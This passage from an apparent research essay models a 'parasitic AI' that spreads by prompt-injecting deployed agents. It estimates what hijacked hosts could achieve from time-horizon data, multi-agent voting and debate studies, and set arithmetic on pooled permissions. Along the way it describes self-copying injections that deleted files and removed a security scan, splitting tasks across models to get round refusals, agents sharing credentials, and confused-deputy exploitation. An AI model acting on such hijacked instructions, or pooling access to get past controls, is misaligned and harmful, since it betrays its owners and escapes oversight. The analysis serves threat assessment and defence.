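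Anderson also expects rogue groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it tries harder to recruit others. If agents sometimes acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals may spread further for the same reason, and attempts to remove a group leave the most persistent goals behind. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence so far is mixed, because the agents at OpenAI kept to the modest aim of doing well on their test. For a parasitic AI, frequent removal could instead favor text that does little except copy itself.

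Cotra's argument is about a laboratory's own agents, and so is Anderson's, except where it covers the espionage campaign that people ran. Neither discusses hijacked agents, whose situation would be very different. OpenAI's agents were working on the same kind of test, with weakened refusals, and the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring. A parasite's hosts would have different owners and different jobs, and would often run on different models.

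One of the causes might also apply to hijacked agents, though. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another. If companies train their commercial models the same way, hijacked agents may also be more willing to take orders from other agents, which would give a parasitic AI a little of the discipline that the Navy gave its navigators.

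### Where the two views part

Both sides expect hijacked agents to misuse the access they have, and both expect better models to make this worse. They disagree on four points:

1. How much one host yields. If a single hijacked session can complete only short, simple tasks before it fails or somebody notices, a parasitic AI needs many successful handoffs to achieve anything large. If one session can do days of skilled work, it needs far fewer.
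2. Whether reasoning adds up. On the low-ceiling view, a thousand hosts with the same model mostly repeat one another's mistakes. The high-ceiling view requires them to solve problems together that defeat each of them alone.
3. Whether access adds up. Separate permissions might remain separate, so that more hosts mean only more victims. Or one host's access might become much more useful once another host can supply what it lacks.
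4. Whether goals and plans persist. A long strategy has to survive copying, refusals, cleanups and changes of model, even though each host reads only part of the record. The low-ceiling view expects it to drift or stall, while the high-ceiling view expects written records and repeated correction to keep it on course.

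## How much one hijacked session can do

How much a parasitic AI gets from one host depends largely on how long a task the host model can finish. METR measures this as a time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at that rate has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

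### How METR measures it

METR pays experienced professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful completion times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

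The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could divide them up. By this standard, a parasite that sends 10,000 scam emails is doing a short task, so a model with a short horizon may be capable enough. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

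*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. They have grown faster since then. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

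METR has since added much longer tasks. Its latest results came out on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

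In METR's original paper, models' 80% time horizons (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is 80% reliable only on tasks of about eight hours.

Time-horizon figures for open-weight models are scarce. METR's list of updates up to May 2026 includes several such models, but the latest, Kimi K2 Thinking, dates from November 2025. As a rough guess, if horizons double every four months, an open-weight model eight months behind the leaders has a quarter of their horizon, or ten hours when theirs is forty.

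The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The half-life model

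A horizon gives the success rate at only one length of task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out the others. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t and a model with horizon h:

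P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With h = 8 hours, a 24-hour task lasts three half-lives, so the agent succeeds 2⁻³ = 12.5% of the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on very short tasks. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

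Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. If he is right, agents also rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

The formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but it goes wrong for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant failure rate after another researcher's analysis had shown that the rate falls during a task for every model in the data. Written in terms of the horizon, the revised formula is:

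P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting k = 1 gives back the original. A smaller k means that failures come mostly early on. AI models cluster around k = 0.6, with little change over the years, while for humans k is about 0.37. A person therefore does better on very long tasks than a model with the same horizon. For a horizon of eight hours, the two versions give:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
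|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% |

This rate could fall even if agents don't become more dependable as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Most agents fail the hard tasks early, so those still working after many hours are mostly doing the easy ones. Performance at very high reliability is also uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

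A parasite could give the same 24-hour task to 20 hosts and hope that one succeeds. If each had a 12.5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 93% if the attempts were independent, which they aren't. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third, so further attempts could make a difference only on the rest. The parasite would also need a way to recognize which attempt had worked.

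### Tests on less tidy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Even in the 2025 paper, models did much worse on messier tasks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

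Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the results by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a hijacked agent that has to decide whether its part of a plan is finished.

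*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, projections based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which puts the projections at about nine and six hours. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the projections are extrapolated from a different index. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier ones in METR's original set.

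Much of what a thief would want from a hijacked agent resembles METR's original tasks. Copying a file or finding a password takes little time, and success is easy to check. Choosing whom to deceive or judging whether a plan is still working is more like the research on which the models did poorly. An AI that works through hijacked agents therefore probably has a much longer time horizon for theft than for strategy.

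### What the parasite can actually use

An agent in METR's tests works only on the test task, and its instructions are legitimate. A parasite works under worse conditions. For one thing, it has to use whatever model the agent's owner has chosen, and an owner who mainly wants help with email has little reason to pay for the best one.

The owner's work also takes up part of the context window. When the window fills, many agents summarize the session so far and continue from the summary, a process called compaction that Simon Willison describes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. A summary that concentrates on the owner's task may leave out the parasite's unfinished work. A summary could also preserve the parasite's instructions, and an agent acts on what its summary contains. Willison notes that OpenAI caught some models in training using compaction to subvert themselves.

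Agents often need a person's help to complete long tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in more than half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded at work estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. In a hijacked session, the person most likely to step in is the agent's owner, who would try to return it to its proper job.

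The owner may also end the session before the parasite has finished. Suppose that a host works four times as fast as a person, so that an eight-hour task takes it two hours. This speed helps somewhat, because the session doesn't have to stay open all day. But if half of all sessions end within two hours, a 50% chance of success falls to 25%. If the host also refuses the task half the time, the chance falls to 12.5%, which is what the simple half-life formula gives for an undisturbed agent on a task three times as long. These interruption and refusal rates are only illustrative, but they show how sharply ordinary obstacles can reduce the chance of finishing a long task.

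A hijacked agent may do better than the tests suggest in one respect. METR compares its agents with a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. A hijacked agent may already have months of notes on its owner's accounts, contacts and habits, so it can skip much of the searching an outsider would have to do.

### Better models and stronger resistance

A more capable host model lets a parasite do more, but it may also be harder to hijack. Progress on resistance was slow at first. In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, fell for more than 30% of targeted attacks. More useful agents also attract more attacks, a point OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes about its browser agent.

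OpenAI has since made much more progress by training an AI, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the attacker was rewarded for each successful injection, while the defending models were rewarded for resisting and completing their original tasks. In one test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It could break nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on these attacks, the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

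GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker, so a different one might do better. A parasite is also more likely to arrive indirectly, through a web page or a tool. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several tests of such attacks, which could still leave a few failures in every hundred attempts. These tests also don't cover a model that reads a poisoned memory file as its own notes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated with such a file in 44% of cases.

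GPT-Red also found the self-copying prompt injections that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Cross reports that these made an agent carry out a harmful task and then repeat the injected text in an email, a file or a code comment. In the simulations, agents deleted a folder of reports and removed a security scan from a build script. The email and file cases used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. A case on the workplace chat service Slack used the stronger GPT-5.5, and one agent followed a chain of messages over several steps. This is slight evidence that a parasite can do more through a stronger model once it has got in. Each example involved a single agent, so none shows how far such a text would spread (a later section compares infection rates across host models). OpenAI plans to include copying of this kind in GPT-Red's training so that future models resist it.

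Whether a parasite gains when its hosts move to a better model may depend on the length of the job. Suppose 1,000 agents receive its text, and 100 take it up if they run on an older model with an 8-hour horizon, but only 10 do if they run on a newer model with a 40-hour horizon. If each host attempts a one-hour task, Ord's revised formula with k = 0.6 predicts 82 successes with the older model and about 9 with the newer one. If each attempts a 500-hour project, or about three months of full-time work, the expected number of successes is 0.03 with the older model and 0.4 with the newer one. These numbers are invented, and 500 hours is far beyond the data behind the formula. Still, better models may reduce the everyday damage a parasite does while making its longest projects more feasible.

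### Learning through notes

When a session ends, the host also forgets whatever it learned but didn't write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this is a basic handicap of language models. In his view, people are useful at work largely because they build up context, learn from their failures and keep making small improvements. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Patel accepted that a model can learn a lot within a session, but he doubted that, in most kinds of work, a written summary could preserve what it learned.

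Notes work much better when the lesson is easy to write down. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) let models keep and revise a file of notes as they worked through a series of problems. Without notes, GPT-4o solved 10% of puzzles from the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers. With notes, it found and saved a short program that solves the puzzles, and reached 99%. Notes also more than doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a set of competition math problems.

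*SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 86 tasks without any saved skills, with skills that people had prepared, and with skills that the agents wrote for themselves. The prepared skills raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, though they made results worse on some tasks. The agents' own skills brought no benefit on average. A parasite could therefore gain a good deal from instructions that a person wrote in advance, but it couldn't count on an ordinary host to write equally good ones.

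Hijacked agents mostly deal with files, accounts and messages, where much of the useful knowledge is facts and procedures, so the saxophone is a somewhat unfair comparison. A note can record which account has access to a folder, or which method failed last week. The skill of noticing that an owner is becoming suspicious is much harder to write down, and a host that had developed it would lose most of it at the end of the session.

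## Whether many hosts can reason better than one

Many hosts together might solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. They could make more attempts, check one another's answers, or divide the problem into parts. Researchers have tested all three methods on teams of ordinary agents. They set up nearly all of those teams to cooperate, so hijacked agents with other work to do would probably do worse.

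### More attempts

If a host has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. One host would have the same chance if it tried 200 times, so the extra hosts mainly save time and spread the cost over more owners.

The 200 attempts also include about 196 wrong answers. This hardly matters if a wrong answer fails visibly, as when a program doesn't pass its tests. Otherwise somebody or something has to pick out the right one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured both how often a model finds the right answer and how well that answer can be picked out, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. The model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But two common ways of choosing among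 the answers, majority voting and a second model trained to score them, stopped improving after about 100 attempts.

A checker that makes mistakes doesn't solve this. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra computing can't separate them from the right ones. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 attempts, it accepts about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right less than 30% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, it accepts about ten times as many of each, so the proportion stays the same.

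### Voting and shared mistakes

In theory, voting is a powerful way for hosts to check one another. If a task has 20 steps and a host gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. If three hosts do every step and the majority decides, each step succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is one host's chance of getting it right. With p = 0.95, this is 99.3%, and they complete the task 86% of the time.

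The second figure holds only if the hosts make errors independently. If half of the errors instead come from steps that every copy of the model gets wrong, three voters complete the task 58% of the time, and adding more voters could not raise this much above 60%.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and gaps. They differ only in their context, the harness around them and the randomness in how they pick words. In one test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have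 different backgrounds and often different models, but still less than among people. Hijacked agents would have some of this variety, because each one carries its owner's notes and tasks.

Statisticians measure the effect of shared errors by the number of independent votes that a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the size of the group, and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of correct votes, p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where p is each member's chance of being right. As the group grows, this variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. It shrinks toward zero only if the votes are independent, in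 which case a group whose members are usually right becomes almost certain to be right.

For copies of a single model, the correlation arises because some questions are much harder for the model than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as such a team grows, its vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 101 hosts has only about a 2% chance of being right.

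Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open-weight models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. At least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single agent. The scores are low partly because the agents had to give their answers before their reasoning. When agents in teams of five read one another's responses and revised their own, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Much of this improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again rather than from teamwork. The improvement was about 26.5 percentage points with one other agent and practically the same with 29, and a single agent given five times as many tokens also improved by 12.4 points.

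Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar sets of questions it did worse than its best member. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible minority readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two votes on a different kind of test.

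This doubt applies less to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns developers of safety systems not to assume that a majority of AI judges will converge on the truth.

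### Discussion and scattered facts

Hosts could also argue about an answer, so that one with a good reason might persuade the rest. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four different models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. In one version they told the team which member had the most expertise on each question:

| Test | Team | Best single model | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
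|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

The teams beat their best member only when they had the hint, and then on four of the five tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. A parasitic AI would rarely have such a hint, because it would need to know in advance which host was likely to be right about each question.

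Even with the hint, the teams failed to use some of what the expert knew. In separate tests based on survival exercises for human teams, members tended to propose a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Compromising also gave the AI teams some protection against a member instructed to sabotage the discussion, who did little damage.

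A group is more likely to outdo its members when each member knows something the others don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favored the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

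The Mythos 5 result is good evidence that a group can solve a problem that no member has enough information to solve alone. It also suggests that hosts should write their facts in one place and let the most capable host decide. That host's reasoning would then limit what the group could solve.

An agent that gathers facts from strangers can also be misled. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes gave false reports. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5's choices remained about 85% accurate, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A defender might therefore easily mislead weaker hosts by posting false notes in a hijacked group's shared store.

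### Dividing the work

How much a team gains from dividing a task depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind the agents worked separately, in another they reported to a coordinator, in a third they debated as equals, and the last combined a coordinator with some discussion between agents. The teams and the single agent had the same tools and the same total budget of tokens. A revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement:

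| Kind of task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. They didn't need one another's results until the end. A single agent had to do all three in turn and didn't get far with any of them.

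Each step in the game depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and then use much of its budget on messages about it.

Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average. They also helped little once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best in the study's own statistical checks. If this pattern holds, teams will become less useful for a given task as models improve, though they may become useful for harder ones. The study used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and teams of at most nine agents, and it tried only 20 examples of each software and command-line task per combination.

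Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less computing to use. A parasitic AI would gain computing with every host, because each owner pays separately, so the study may overstate what it would lose by using many hosts. Coordination would still use up part of the gain. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, the added overhead outweighed the savings.

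Anthropic had a larger group of agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a task that divides easily. Each of the 45 agents had a virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same instruction. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

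Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because it used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used only 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were also outside the core code that the independent agents were limited to. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

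The group did gain something from working together. Its members built tools, specialized in different kinds of flaw, and could choose where to search. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so running both would find more than running either alone. The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinated group using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Anderson argues that this experiment understates the value of coordination in a real attack. An agent can find a flaw in one piece of code without help, but an attacker often has to combine several flaws. Current models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, though they can reason about the connection when asked. One agent might therefore help another just by telling it what to look for. This is plausible, but the flaw search didn't test it.

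Agents did much worse when their work depended on one another. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. Agents running older models made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned most of those changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

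Hosts might also obstruct one another because their owners want different things. In another experiment, Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. The agents soon began to sabotage one another. They reached a truce in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

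### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for dividing a task into parts comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, a stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier research had found that leading models failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

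Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system made separate calls to the model for each move. Each call received a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It threw away responses that were too long or badly formatted, because these often meant the model had become confused.

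If each call is right with probability p, the required lead is k votes and there are s steps, the chance of a perfect run is at least:

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a run of a million steps would almost certainly fail without voting. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

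The formula again assumes independent errors. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model never made an error on the same step in two separate runs, which is why voting worked so well. A few steps in the full run were still unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had consistently preferred a wrong move on even one step, the solution would have been ruined.

Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of execution rather than insight, because they supplied the strategy. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The system added reliability, but it needed ordinary software to count the votes and pass the correct position to the next call. A parasitic AI would have to get hosts to do this or find software on their machines that could. It would also need a task that somebody had already broken into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues call the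 results promising from early experiments in which agents divided up multiplications of large numbers themselves, but a plan to deceive people is much harder to divide than a multiplication.

### Combining weak and strong models

A parasitic AI's hosts would probably run on models of very different ability. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that such a mixture can be dangerous even if each model seems safe when tested alone. A strong model may refuse harmful requests that a weak one accepts but can't carry out. The researchers gave the strong model only the parts of a task that were difficult but harmless in themselves, left the rest to the weak one, and got harmful results much more often than with either model alone.

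Later work suggests that combining models is mainly a way around refusals. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that the benefit came from the strong model's answers. When the strong model was willing to answer the whole question directly, splitting it up made the results worse. A parasitic AI can therefore combine models to get help that a strong host would otherwise refuse to give, but there is no sign that the combination reasons better than the strong model alone.

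Experiments on legitimate teams mostly agree. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. One odd exception was a team in which a weak Claude model coordinated strong ones, which scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong ones. Coordinated teams generally did better with strong workers than with a strong coordinator. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams didn't beat their best member on questions with one right answer, although a team of five small models beat all of its members at rough numerical estimates.

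### Where the best host remains the limit

Some problems depend on an idea that the host model practically never produces. More attempts can turn a 2% chance into near certainty, but they don't help when the chance is practically zero. Hosts running the same model mostly miss the same ideas, though a host running another model might produce the right one. The other hosts would then have to recognize it, and both the voting and the discussion experiments suggest that they often wouldn't.

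A parasitic AI also can't reason better than its best host when nobody can test an answer quickly. It may take months to find out whether a long-term plan is any good, so the AI couldn't try 200 plans and keep the one that worked. If the hosts voted, they would tend to choose the kind of plan their model usually suggests. Adding hosts doesn't help either when each decision depends closely on the last, as in the planning game.

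Using many hosts is much more promising for a large search whose results are easy to check, or for a long procedure whose steps are already known. One host could often do such work alone with enough time and tokens, but a hijacked session may end before it finishes. Hosts can also pool facts when no single host has them all, provided that one of them is capable enough to see what the facts mean together. Weaker hosts could follow a written method, as GPT-4.1 mini did in the puzzle, but the parasitic AI would still depend on its best host to devise that method.

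## Whether access granted to separate hosts adds up

A parasitic AI might complete tasks that need more access than any single host has. A host without an email tool cannot send email, however capable its model, but another host may have one. Suppose one agent can read a confidential contract but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can send outside mail but can't open the contract. If both can edit the same wiki, the first can copy the contract there and the second can send it on. Neither could have leaked it alone, so this task lies outside the union of A₁ and A₂, although neither host had to reason any better.

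### The union of permissions

On the most generous assumptions, a population of hosts can do whatever at least one host has permission to do, plus whatever that access leads to. If Pᵢ stands for the permissions of host i, the population starts with a reach of:

R₀ = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Some of this access exposes credentials for other systems. A mailbox may contain the password to a shared drive, where somebody has left the key to a server. Let E(R) be the extra access that credentials found within reach R would give. Each round of searching then extends the reach:

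Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ E(Rₖ)

The search ends when a round adds nothing new, and the last set is the population's full reach.

Hosts can pool some kinds of access more easily than others. A host can send the others anything it can read, including passwords and keys, which OpenAI's agents shared during the attack on Hugging Face. But when a host's harness hides a credential from the model, the other hosts can only ask that host to act for them. Security specialists call an agent that goes along with such a request a confused deputy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes language models as especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

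### An example with three rare rights

Suppose that 0.5% of hosts hold a particular administrative right, such as the right to create user accounts. The chance that at least one of 500 hosts holds it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If a plan needs three such rights, and hosts hold them independently of one another, the chance that the 500 hosts hold all three among them is about 77%. The chance that a given host holds all three is 0.005³, or one in eight million.

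| Number of hosts | At least one holds a given right | All three rights are present somewhere | One host holds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 6% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 500 | 92% | 77% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 in 8,000 |

This is the best argument for the high ceiling so far, because adding hosts brings an enormous gain that doesn't depend on better reasoning. The gain shrinks quickly for rarer rights, though. If only one agent in 100,000 holds a right, a parasite needs about 250,000 hosts for a 92% chance that at least one of them holds it. That is more than the 220,000 OpenClaw instances counted in early 2026. If no agent holds the right, adding hosts helps only if one of them finds a credential that grants it.

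### What the sum leaves out

The 77% is only the chance that the three rights exist somewhere among the hosts. To use them, the holders must find one another, believe the messages they receive, act in time and still have their access when their turn comes. Suppose each holder has an 80% chance of seeing a request, a 50% chance of acting on it and a 70% chance of still having access by then. Only 28% of holders would then be usable. The chance of having at least one usable holder for a given right falls from 92% to 50%, and the chance of having one for each of the three rights falls from 77% to 13%. The parasite would need about 1,800 hosts to bring that chance back to 77%. These percentages are invented, but they show that such obstacles raise the number of hosts a plan needs without ruling it out.

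Trust may be the hardest of these to obtain. Reid and colleagues advise organizations whose agents deal with strangers on the open internet to assume that any stranger may be hostile. An agent can judge a stranger only by its behavior over many interactions, and a hostile agent can fake good behavior. Hosts of a parasitic AI would have the same difficulty trusting one another, since a defender could pose as a host and ask the others what they can access.

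The example also leaves out which organization each host belongs to. A plan that needs three kinds of administrative rights at one company isn't helped by having each kind at a different company. Suppose 1,000 companies have ten agents each, and at each company one agent can create payments and another can approve them. A parasite that hijacks 500 of the 10,000 agents at random will control both at only 2.5 companies on average (1,000 × 0.05²). If it instead spreads between agents at the same company until it has all 500 agents at 50 companies, it controls both at all 50. For a plan against a particular organization, how the text spreads may therefore matter more than how many hosts it reaches.

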